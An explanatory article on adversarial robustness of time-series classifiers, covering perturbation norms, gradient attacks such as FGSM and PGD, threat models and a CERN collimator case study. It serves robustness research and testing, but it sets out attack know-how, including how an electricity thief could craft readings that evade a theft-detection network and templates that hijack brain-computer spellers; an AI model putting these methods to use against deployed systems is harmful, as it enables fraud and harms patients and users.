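# Adversarial robustness of time-series classifiers and what influence measures say about it

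## What adversarial noise does to a time-series classifier

A time series is a list of measurements in a fixed order, usually taken at regular intervals, such as the voltage of a heart trace, the power a house draws every half hour, or the number of packets crossing a network link. A time-series classifier is a model that takes a time series and returns a class. In a medical example from *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020), engineers train a model on labelled heart traces from healthy people and from patients with a heart disease, then use it to sort new traces. Like any classifier, such a model gets some ordinary signals wrong. It can also get a signal wrong that it previously got right, if someone adds a small, carefully chosen change called an adversarial perturbation. Whoever makes the change is called the attacker, even if that person is an engineer testing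 her own model.

### From measurements to a class

Many time series have several channels, which record different quantities at the same moments. In *TSViz*, Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2018) built a practice dataset of 60,000 sequences, each with 50 time steps and three channels (pressure, temperature and torque). Their model had to classify each sequence as normal or anomalous. Each sequence contains 150 numbers, so an attacker allowed to alter the whole sequence can change 150 values.

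Much of the work on attacks concerns one-dimensional convolutional networks. These networks are built from filters, short rows of weights that slide along the signal one step at a time. At each step, a network with a filter of length 8 multiplies the 8 readings under the filter by the 8 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The output is a new series, which is high wherever the signal resembles the shape of the filter. Each later layer runs its own filters over the output of the layer before it. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, attacked a network with nine of these layers, each holding 64 or 128 filters of length 8, 5 or 3. After the ninth layer, their network averages each filter's output over time, which gives 128 numbers regardless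 of the signal's length. The final layer computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each class.

Those sums are the logits, raw scores of any size and either sign. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, so it is 1 here if the first class is correct. The model errs when the margin is negative. Softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so an attacker only has to push the margin below zero.

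The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −ln 0.665 or about 0.41. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for every reading in the signal. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that reading increases slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries by applying the chain rule repeatedly. Training uses the same method to compute the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the signal to raise it.

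### What counts as a small change

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define an adversarial example as a changed signal that stays within a distance epsilon (the budget) of the original but gets a different class. They also describe the problem as a search for the smallest change that flips the class. Testing with a fixed budget shows how many signals keep their class, while searching for the smallest change shows how far each signal is from being misclassified.

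The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single point, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of 100 readings moves up or down by 0.1, the change has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 1. A single spike of height 1, with the other 99 readings untouched, also has an L2 size of 1, but its L-infinity size is ten times larger. An epsilon therefore means little without its norm and unit. On signals rescaled to a standard deviation of one, 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, while in raw volts it could be tiny or huge relative to the signal.

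### Chosen noise against random noise

A model much simpler than a neural network can serve as an example. It multiplies each of 100 readings by a weight and adds the products to get a score, then returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, the signal's score is 0.4, and the attacker may change each reading by at most 0.1.

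The attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight and raises every reading with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the 100 changes together reduce it by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, and the predicted class changes.

If a coin flip instead decides the direction of the change at each point, the change is exactly as large as before in both norms, but each reading now shifts the score up or down by 0.005 at random, and most of the shifts cancel. The variances add up to 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, so the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical random change thus moves the score by a tenth as much as the chosen one. The score would fall to zero only if at least 90 of the 100 shifts lowered it, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 10^17. Someone could test this model with random noise for years and wrongly conclude that no change within the budget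 can break it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule for the chosen case. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score moves by epsilon × m × n. For random signs and weights of equal size, the standard deviation is epsilon × m × √n. Keeping the weights at 0.05 and epsilon at 0.1 gives:

| Signal length | Shift from chosen signs | Standard deviation with random signs | Ratio |
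|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 50 |

The middle columns are a bit artificial, because a model for longer signals would probably have smaller weights. The last column does not depend on the size of the weights, and it fits Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' observation that networks trained on short series were harder to fool.

The same gap appears in L2. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise must be at least 15 times larger than adversarial noise to cause a misclassification. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) then proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial one, up to constants that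 are rather loose for a single direction. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where two classes tie) curves only mildly, though the curvature they can allow shrinks as d grows. They also studied a mixed case that matters for signals, in which the attacker chooses the worst change within m randomly drawn dimensions, and the factor becomes √(d/m). An attacker who controls one percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only 10 times the unrestricted minimum, whether d is a thousand or a million.

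Researchers dispute whether any of this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their evidence was an attack that treats the network as linear and takes one step along the signs of the gradient. It made one network misread 89.4 percent of a set of handwritten digits, at an epsilon of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the linearity assumption that gave evidence against it. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, and tended to cross more of them than paths in random directions did.

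The strictly linear explanation therefore looks wrong, at least for the image networks in that test. The hundred-point example is still a fair illustration of how small aligned changes add up, because the analysis by Fawzi and colleagues relies on a fairly flat decision boundary, and a network's output can bend a good deal on the way to the boundary without the boundary itself being very curved. However, the example cannot predict the shift for a particular deep network, which can only be found by running the attack.

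*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows the same gap between random and adversarial noise in recordings from brain-computer interface spellers, which let a person type using electrical signals picked up from the scalp. Gaussian noise had almost no effect on the output. Adversarial noise of the same energy made one type of speller produce whatever character the attacker wanted, with an average success rate above 90 percent, though the noise had less than a hundredth of the signal's energy. The spellers used conventional pipelines, with feature extraction followed by a simple classifier such as logistic regression, so the weakness is evidently not limited to deep learning.

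### How the attacks reached signals

Work on adversarial examples for neural networks began with images (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues extended it to sequences in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next, and this loop makes the chain rule hard to apply directly. They unrolled the loop into a chain with one copy of the network per time step, so that the gradient could pass back through it. Their classifier sorted movie reviews into positive and negative. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made it misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. Unlike sensor readings, words are not continuous, so one cannot nudge a word by 0.1. But they pointed out that the gradient-sign step also works on recurrent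 networks when the inputs are continuous.

*Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures* (Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues, 2018) may describe the first attack on a time-series classifier proper. The target was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new signal the class of the most similar stored signal. This classifier has no convenient gradient, so Oregi and colleagues built a smoothed version and used its gradients.

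It is unclear who first studied adversarial noise in deep time-series models. Siddiqui and colleagues posted *TSViz* in February 2018, and its 2020 revision presents the work as the first attempt to understand the problem. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who cite Oregi's group, also knew of no earlier study of deep models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) believed that nobody had carried out an attack like theirs, which used a second network to generate the perturbations. Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) made the same claim for multichannel signals in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, although both networks in *TSViz* already took multichannel input. These groups were probably working in parallel without having read each other's work, so it seems safest to disregard claims to be first in this literature.

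The field is still small compared with adversarial research on images, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) describes it as an emerging area. Newer architectures are still vulnerable. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers, and a ten-step gradient attack changed the transformer's prediction on 67 to 97 percent of test signals, depending on the dataset. However, their perturbation budgets were large, at 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised signals.

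### Who would want such errors

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' first example is food testing, where a network classifies a coffee sample as Robusta or Arabica from a curve produced by a spectrometer. The readings run along a spectrum rather than over time, but the model handles them as it would a time series. Arabica sells for more, so a seller of Robusta has a motive to alter the curve. A butcher whose beef contains heart, tripe, kidney or liver has a similar motive. The researchers altered stored curves and never tampered with an instrument, so it remains unclear how a fraudster would alter a curve before it reached the classifier.

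Attacker access is much more plausible in electricity metering, because the thief has the meter at home. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, considered a customer who reports false readings to a utility that screens for theft with a neural network. The customer wants the lowest possible total, whether or not the false readings resemble the true ones, but no reading may be negative and the network must classify them as normal. The attack therefore starts from 48 half-hourly readings close to zero and adjusts them until they pass. The thief need not see the utility's network, and can instead train a substitute on other data and hope that readings that fool the substitute also fool the utility. They found that extremely low readings could get through, in a dataset where an ordinary day came to about 32 kilowatt-hours.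 The attack has no epsilon limiting how far the false readings can be from the true ones, so a test that allowed only small changes would miss it.

Attacks on brain-computer spellers harm the user, and Zhang and colleagues say the harm ranges from frustration to severe misdiagnosis in clinical use. Earlier work had mostly overlooked that an attacker who needs the complete signal to compute a perturbation is too late to add it. Zhang and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by using a fixed template, prepared in advance from training data, that can be added as soon as the recording starts. On a second type of speller, which identifies a character by the frequency at which it flickers, the templates succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time for six of eight people. The other two people's signals showed some resistance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to individual differences.

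Adversarial tests can be useful even when there is no attacker. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) reports adversarial tests of a classifier at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, where the concern is noise from the sensors and the beam. An adversarial search finds failures that random trials would almost never hit, but such a failure may be so improbable that no real sensor will ever produce it, as with the 1.5 in 10^17 above.

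Real disturbances, however, rarely change each reading at random. Zhang and colleagues found that a plain sine wave at one of the speller's own flicker frequencies did more damage than Gaussian noise of comparable energy, although nobody had optimised the wave against the model. A drifting sensor or a hum from the power supply also pushes many readings in a coordinated way, and the damage could fall anywhere between the random case and the worst case.

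## Deciding which changes to a signal to allow

Before running any attack, a tester has to specify the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, which readings the attacker can change and by how much, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or just any error. Programmers wrote much of the available attack software with images in mind, so its default settings can be badly wrong for signals. When Fink and colleagues tested the classifier at CERN, they measured a robust accuracy of 9.5 percent with a default set-up and 79.4 percent with one that followed the real noise and preprocessing.

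### What the attacker knows and can reach

A white-box attacker can read the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or a substitute for it. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, prefers white-box tests because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret leaks, and because a black-box attacker can often train a copy of the model from its answers and attack that instead.

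An attack loses some of its strength when it is developed on a substitute model and then used on the real target. In *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, Belkhouja (2024) built a substitute for a classifier of phone accelerometer readings. Noise patterns that fooled the substitute on 90 percent of signals fooled the target on 75 percent, and patterns that fooled the substitute on 70 percent fooled the target on 45 percent. White-box results therefore somewhat overstate the risk from an attacker without access to the model, which is usually safer than understating it.

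Most norms treat every reading as equally open to change, but few real attackers can change them all. Someone who tampers with wearable sensors may reach only a few of them, and Belkhouja found that attackers needed a larger epsilon when they controlled fewer channels. That fits Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) factor. Still, one-step attacks on 30 percent of the channels raised the error rate to as much as 20 percent, and on a smart-home dataset a multi-step attack on fewer than 40 percent of the channels cut accuracy by 80 percent.

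Some limits apply in only one direction. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2020) attacked a network-traffic classifier by altering only the attacker's own packets. The packets could become longer but not shorter, because a shorter packet carries less data. The gaps between them could grow but not shrink, because data cannot travel faster than the link allows. A norm treats an increase and a decrease of the same size alike, so the tester has to add these rules separately, like the rule that the electricity thief's false readings may not be negative.

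### Five ways to measure a small change

The table applies five measures to a toy signal with readings 0, 1, 0, 0. Roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring entries of the perturbation, and a smoothness constraint caps it. DTW stands for dynamic time warping.

| New signal | L-infinity | L2 squared | DTW | Roughness | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
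| Spike one step late: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Everything higher: 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | up by 0.1 | unchanged |
| Zigzag: 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | unchanged | 0.50 to 0.44 |

The late spike is by far the largest change under three of the measures, and no change at all under the others.

L-infinity is the easiest measure to tie to a sensor. If the noise in each reading has a known standard deviation, the tester can set epsilon to a multiple of it. The multiple should depend on the signal's length. A single reading with Gaussian noise stays within three standard deviations 99.7 percent of the time, but all 600 independent readings in a window do so only about 20 percent of the time. All 600 stay within four standard deviations about 96 percent of the time. L2 is more natural when the total energy of the disturbance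 is limited, as with a weak transmitter that injects interference, but it lets the attacker put the whole change into one spike. Hartl and colleagues chose L1, which adds up the absolute changes. That makes sense for packets, where every extra byte and every delay is a disadvantage to the sender.

Dynamic time warping lets one reading in the first signal match several consecutive readings in the second. To compute it, one fills in a grid with a row for each reading of signal x and a column for each reading of signal z:

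C(i, j) = (x_i − z_j)² + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

The value in the last corner is the distance. For the late spike, the first 0 of the original matches both leading zeros of the new signal, the spike matches the spike, and the original's two remaining zeros match the new signal's final zero. The values in every matched pair are equal, so the distance is 0.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that DTW suits signals better than L2. They prove that any bound on DTW distance allows every signal that the same bound on squared L2 distance allows, and others too. Matching each reading with the one at the same time step is a permitted alignment, and its squared differences add up to the squared L2 distance. DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total, so the DTW distance is never larger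 than the squared L2 distance, and it can be smaller, as in cases like the late spike.

Another argument against L2 attacks is that they can change a signal's true class. In WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer recordings of six activities, some signals from different activities were within an L2 distance of 2 of each other. Standard gradient attacks needed an epsilon of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70 percent of signals. An attack that large might make a walking signal really look like another activity, in which case the model would be right to change its answer.

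The theorem does not solve this problem. If the L2 ball contains signals that truly belong to another class, the DTW ball with the same bound contains them too. DTW helps only if a much smaller DTW bound is enough to make the model misclassify. The WISDM figures are weak evidence, because a distance of 2 between signals from different classes does not mean that every change of size 2 alters a signal's true class. Better evidence comes from a plot of one dataset, where signals of the same class cluster more tightly under DTW than under L2.

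Whether DTW is suitable probably depends on whether timing carries meaning. In activity recognition it often does not, since people walk at different speeds. A cardiologist, however, reads the intervals between the parts of a heartbeat, and stretching a flat interval does not increase the DTW distance. Belkhouja and colleagues had a related problem and had to exclude alignments that matched a few time steps to very many, because the resulting signals no longer resembled the original.

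A smoothness constraint rules out the jagged noise that gradient attacks tend to produce, which is easy to spot and which many sensors could not record. But *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* reports that frequency-limited attacks on classifiers of heart and brain signals did the most damage between 0 and 5 hertz, the slowest part of the range. A tester who allows only slow changes may therefore still be allowing the most damaging ones.

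The fifth option is to require that the altered signal keep certain summary statistics, such as its mean and standard deviation. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, take this approach, arguing that L2 and similar distances come from work on images and fit signals badly. The approach has some appeal because engineers often describe signals by such statistics, but many statistics ignore order. Shuffling the readings of a heartbeat leaves the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum unchanged, though the result no longer resembles the original. A constraint on statistics therefore needs to include some that depend on order or be combined with a limit on distance.

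### Which measure matches human judgement

There is little evidence about what people notice. Wessell showed six medical professionals 206 altered heart traces and 13 natural ones, and asked whether each was natural or computer-generated. He made the altered traces with attacks that measured the size of a change by L-infinity, L2, the Wasserstein distance or mixtures of the last two. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between the running totals of two signals, so it is small when a spike moves by one step and grows as the spike moves farther. To keep the comparison fair, he took the traces for each measure from attacks with similar success rates, mostly 90 to 95 percent.

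The readers accepted 40.0 percent of the L2 traces, 43.1 percent of the L-infinity traces and 45.8 percent of the Wasserstein traces as natural. None of the differences Wessell tested was statistically significant. The readers also accepted only 51 percent of the real traces, so they were more or less guessing. One of them explained afterwards that physicians have little experience with plots of a single heartbeat. In a side-by-side plot of one trace, Wessell himself found the L2 version closest to the original, although the readers accepted L2 traces least often.

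So human perception does not yet give a good reason to prefer any of these distances. Wessell suggests showing readers the original trace beside the altered one and asking how much someone has changed it, which would be a better test. For many classifiers, perception hardly matters because nobody looks at the raw signal. In those cases, the limits set by the sensor, the attacker and the physics are a better guide to the budget than what a person would notice.

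### Normalisation and padding

Most classifiers receive preprocessed readings. A common first step is z-normalisation, which subtracts each window's mean from its readings and divides the results by the window's standard deviation. For example, the readings 10, 12 and 14 have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 (dividing by n − 1, here and below), so the network receives −1, 0 and 1.

Attack software usually perturbs what the network receives. Suppose it raises the middle value by 0.1, giving −1, 0.1 and 1. These values have a mean of 0.033, but z-normalisation always produces a mean of 0, so no recording could have produced them. Normalising the signal again to repair it would give roughly −1.032, 0.067 and 0.965. All three values would then differ from the originals, the change in the middle would be a third smaller, and the network may well return the original class.

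Fink and colleagues prove the general statement in the same way. For any normalised window that is not flat, and any epsilon above zero, changing a single entry by less than epsilon can move the mean away from 0 or the standard deviation away from 1, so every epsilon-ball contains points that match no real signal. With three readings, signals with mean 0 form a plane through the origin, and those that also have standard deviation 1 form a circle on that plane. The L-infinity ball around −1, 0, 1 is a solid cube, and only a short arc of the circle runs through it. With more readings, the circle becomes a higher-dimensional sphere, which still has no volume in the space around it, so almost every point in the ball matches no real signal.

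The mismatch can be small. In a window of 600 readings, the two conditions remove only two dimensions, and an impossible point may lie very close to a possible one. Raising one reading by 0.1 shifts the mean by less than 0.0002. The mismatch is more serious when an attack pushes many readings in the same direction, because normalisation completely removes the part of the push they share. The proof establishes that the mismatch exists, but an experiment is needed to measure how much it matters for a given classifier.

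If each window is normalised separately, a budget in normalised units can allow a hundred times less change, in volts or degrees, for one window than for another. For example, the readings 10, 12 and 14 normalise to −1, 0 and 1, and so do 10, 10.02 and 10.04. A change of 0.1 after normalisation corresponds to a change of 0.2 in the first recording but only 0.002 in the second. Stating the budget in signal space, on the measurements as recorded, avoids this.

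Padding causes a simpler error. When windows vary in length, engineers often add zeros at one end to reach the length the network expects. Those zeros were never measured, so no disturbance can change them, but attack software treats them as part of the signal unless it is configured to leave them fixed.

### The CERN collimator classifier

The Large Hadron Collider circulates beams of particles in a ring 27 kilometres long, and some of the particles stray. Bent crystals can steer, or channel, these stray particles into an absorber before they damage equipment or heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. At the collider's top energy, according to D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues, a crystal efficiently channels only particles that arrive within 2.5 microradians (about 0.00014 degrees) of its planes.

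To find the angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. When channeling starts, losses near the crystal usually fall and the absorber monitor shows a sharp peak. A convolutional network sorts windows of this two-channel recording into three classes: channeling, no channeling, and partial well, a weaker trapping effect at the wrong angle. Ricci and colleagues trained it on a dataset of 1,689 expert-labelled examples. The pipeline z-normalises each channel of each window and pads it on the left with zeros to 630 time steps. The network then applies two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters, averages over time and computes one logit per class. It classified 93.9 percent of 296 test windows correctly.

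If the network misses real channeling, the operators have to repeat the scan. If it reports channeling at a poor angle, they may stop too early, and the crystal will work less well. Most alignment takes place with low-intensity beams, so the usual consequence is lost machine time.

Fink and colleagues distinguish two sources of noise. Readout electronics disturb each channel independently, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. They therefore write the change at time t in channel c as

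change(t, c) = shared budget(c) × u(t) + own budget(c) × v(t, c)

where the attacker chooses every u and v between −1 and 1. There is one u for each time step, common to both channels, and a separate v for each channel. The shared budget was 0.10 and the own budget 0.02, in units of the channel's standard deviation within the window. They chose these values as a cautious upper limit, after studying the noise in normal recordings.

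Under this model either channel can move by up to 0.12, but the two can never move apart by more than 0.04. An ordinary L-infinity ball with epsilon 0.12 would let one channel rise by 0.12 while the other falls by 0.12, a gap of 0.24. Channeling itself appears as a fall in one channel and a rise in the other, so the ordinary ball lets the attacker add or erase a faint copy of the pattern the network is meant to detect, which beam fluctuations would rarely do. A weakness of the model is that its budgets grow with the window's standard deviation. A window with a tall peak therefore gets a larger allowance for electronic noise, although the electronics are probably no noisier.

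Standard tools cannot handle this noise model directly, so Fink and colleagues put a wrapper in front of the network. It works as follows:

1. The attack tool proposes values for u and v between −1 and 1, which to the tool is just an L-infinity ball with epsilon 1.
2. The wrapper multiplies them by the budgets and the channel's original standard deviation, and adds the result to the recorded window.
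3. It computes a fresh mean and standard deviation from the altered window, normalises it, and sets the padded positions to zero.
4. The network classifies the result, and the gradient of the loss passes back through all of these steps to u and v.

The attack then tests only signals that the noise model allows and the pipeline could produce. The wrapper works with any gradient-based attack. It is harder to combine with tools for proving robustness, because many of them cannot handle the square root and division in z-normalisation.

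Fink and colleagues tested how much each part of the wrapper mattered by running the same gradient attack with parts missing, in two widely used libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They recorded robust accuracy in two ways. The tool-reported figure counts the successes the attack reports without checking them. For the pipeline-checked figure, they rebuilt each altered signal as a recording, checked that it was admissible and ran it through the deployed classifier.

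| Set-up | Library | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full wrapper | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Attack may change the padding | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Naive, with padding masked and signal renormalised | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Naive, without either | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

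With the naive set-up in the last row, Foolbox counted about 268 of the 296 windows as failures, but the check confirmed only about 69 of them. A tester who trusted this count would have concluded that the classifier was almost useless under noise.

Checking afterwards is not enough either, because a classifier that looked too fragile before the check can look too robust after it. In the padding row, the checked figure of 0.919 is close to the accuracy with no noise, and well above the 0.838 that the same library found with the full wrapper. Much of the attack's search had evidently gone into altering zeros that could not really be changed, so it missed failures that a better-directed attack found.

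The row with 0.669 in both columns is odd. If those perturbations obeyed the noise model, the full wrapper's attack missed many failures and 0.794 is too high. More likely, the check was looser than the noise model. Fink and colleagues say it covered the padding and the limits on each channel, but they do not mention testing whether the two channels move together. In that case, 0.669 is the robust accuracy against less constrained noise, and the difference from 0.794 is roughly how much requiring the shared component raises robust accuracy. The paper does not establish which explanation is right.

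The two libraries' results also differ by about 13 windows on the full wrapper, even with the same attack and settings. An attack can show that failures exist but can't rule out others, so the lower robust accuracy is the better estimate. The size of the budget matters even more. Halving both budgets raised robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.872, and doubling them lowered it to 0.392, so a claim that this classifier is robust means little without the noise measurements used to justify the budget.

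### Channels computed from other channels

Engineers often give a classifier extra channels computed from the measured ones, such as a derivative, a moving average or the magnitude of a three-axis acceleration. An attacker who alters a measurement changes these channels too, but cannot set them independently of the measurements.

Suppose a sensor records temperatures of 20, 21, 23 and 24 degrees, and a second channel holds the differences, 1, 2 and 1. Raising the third temperature by 0.1 changes the differences to 1, 2.1 and 0.9, because that temperature is used to calculate both of the last two. An attack that treated the second channel as independent could raise all three differences by 0.1 and leave the temperatures alone, but then the differences would add up to 4.3 degrees while the temperatures rose by only 4. Over 100 steps the discrepancy could reach 10 degrees. When the differences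 are calculated from temperatures that may each change by at most 0.1, their sum over any stretch can change by at most 0.2.

The attack should perturb only the measured channels. As with normalisation, the wrapper should compute the derived channels, so that gradients pass through the computation. The exception is an attacker who can tamper with the data after that computation and so set the derived channels to any values, though the defender can detect the tampering by recomputing them.

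Some derived quantities are not labelled as such. For example, the gap between two packets is the difference between their sending times. If a sender delays one packet by 5 milliseconds and sends the rest on schedule, the next gap shrinks by 5 milliseconds, which Hartl and colleagues' rules forbid. To lengthen one gap within these rules, the sender has to delay every later packet as well.

### Sliding windows

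Many classifiers run continuously on the most recent window of a signal. At CERN the window moves forward one reading at a time, so each reading appears in many windows. If a tester attacks each window separately, the same reading may be raised slightly in one window and lowered slightly in the next, which no real disturbance could do. The perturbation to each reading therefore has to be the same in every window that contains it. This is another reason to work in signal space, because each window is normalised with its own mean and standard deviation, and a single change to the recording takes a different value in every window after normalisation.

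Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that are all misclassified under one consistent perturbation. The sequence is maximal if it cannot be extended, spurious if it is only one window long, and smooth if the class probabilities change little from each window to the next. Smoothness matters because the operators look at the probability curve over the whole scan, and a sudden blip would probably make them suspicious.

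Consistency between overlapping windows gives the attacker much less freedom. Once the attacker has perturbed one window, they can choose only the change to the newest reading in the next. Proving that a sequence of errors must stop is much harder than proving that it can continue, because it requires ruling out every permitted value for that reading rather than finding one that causes another error.

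For a demonstration, they used one recorded scan that contained all three classes and targeted 16 consecutive windows (190 to 205) whose true class was "channeling". They optimised a single perturbation against all 16 windows, within the usual budget. It changed the predictions from "channeling" to "partial well" across the targeted region, and the probabilities changed smoothly, although the attack didn't require that. The rest of the scan looked unchanged. Operators who relied on the curve could have missed the correct angle.

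This was a single scan, chosen because it was suitable, so it doesn't show how often such sequences exist. The attack also needed the whole recording in advance, which a live attacker would not have. But it does show that errors caused by small perturbations are not always isolated, so averaging over neighbouring windows may not remove them.

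## Running the standard gradient attacks

Most published results on attacking signals come from four methods first developed for images: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four are white-box attacks that follow a gradient with respect to the input. The first three search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget, while Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

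### One large step

FGSM is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used to support their linear explanation. As a formula, it is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the signal, y its label, and ∇L(x, y) the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal. The sign function maps positive entries of the gradient to +1, negative entries to −1, and zeros to 0.

This extends the attack on the hundred-reading model to any network by using the gradient instead of the weights. Every reading moves by the full ε, however small its gradient entry. For logistic regression the score is linear, so no other perturbation that changes each reading by at most ε does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. With an ε of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99 percent.

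In a deep network the slope can change along the way. Take a made-up classifier with two readings and two classes, whose margin is

margin = 0.14 − x1 − 0.1·x2 + 15·x1·x2

The signal starts at (0, 0), where the margin is 0.14, and epsilon is 0.1. With two classes, lowering the margin is equivalent to raising the loss. At the start, the margin falls when either reading rises, so FGSM raises both and lands on (0.1, 0.1). The first three terms now add up to 0.03, but the product term adds 0.15, so the margin rises to 0.18. The margin never drops below about 0.12 when both readings rise by the same amount, so a tester who ran only FGSM would count this signal as robust at any epsilon.

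FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass per signal, so it is good for checking that the set-up works or for roughly comparing many models. But a model that resists FGSM may still be easy to fool with other attacks.

### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed the basic iterative method, which recomputes the gradient as it goes:

1. Start from the original signal.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point, and move every reading by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
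3. Clip the result, which means pulling any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of iterations, T.

In the two-reading example, the attack moves in steps of 0.05 in the direction opposite to the slopes, which are the rates at which the margin changes as each reading rises.

| Point | Margin | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Next move |
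|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.14 | −1 | −0.1 | raise both |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1225 | −0.25 | 0.65 | raise x1, lower x2 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.04 | −1 | 1.4 | x1 is at its limit, lower x2 |
| (0.1, −0.05) | −0.03 | −1.75 | 1.4 | class has flipped |

After one step the slope in x2 has changed sign, which FGSM misses because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. A fourth step would reach (0.1, −0.1), where the margin is −0.10, the lowest value within the budget.

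PGD, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, runs the same loop from a random point within the budget. The loop can get stuck, so the tester usually repeats it from several random points and counts the signal as broken if any run succeeds. From (−0.05, 0.08), for example, the attack moves to (−0.1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.08, and stays there because both slopes push it against the edge of the budget. With very small steps, the attack gets stuck there from every starting point where x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.06, which is about a quarter of the square. One random start would miss the failure about a quarter of the time, but five would all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time.

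For an L2 budget, PGD divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it becomes longer than epsilon.

Baronov and colleagues choose a step size α between ε/T and ε. At ε/T, the attack reaches the edge of the budget only if it never changes direction. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, set PGD's step to 2.5ε/T. Each reading can then move 2.5ε in total, which is more than enough to cross the 2ε-wide allowed range from any random start. AutoPGD instead adapts its step size during the run. Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, selected it as one of seven attacks to test on 14 deep architectures.

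Researchers use the names of these attacks loosely, so it helps to read the formula in each paper. For instance, the iterative FGSM of Sokerin and colleagues has no clipping, and its epsilon is the size of a single step. Forty steps of 0.05, the largest they tried, could move a reading by 2, which is 20 times the budget in many other studies.

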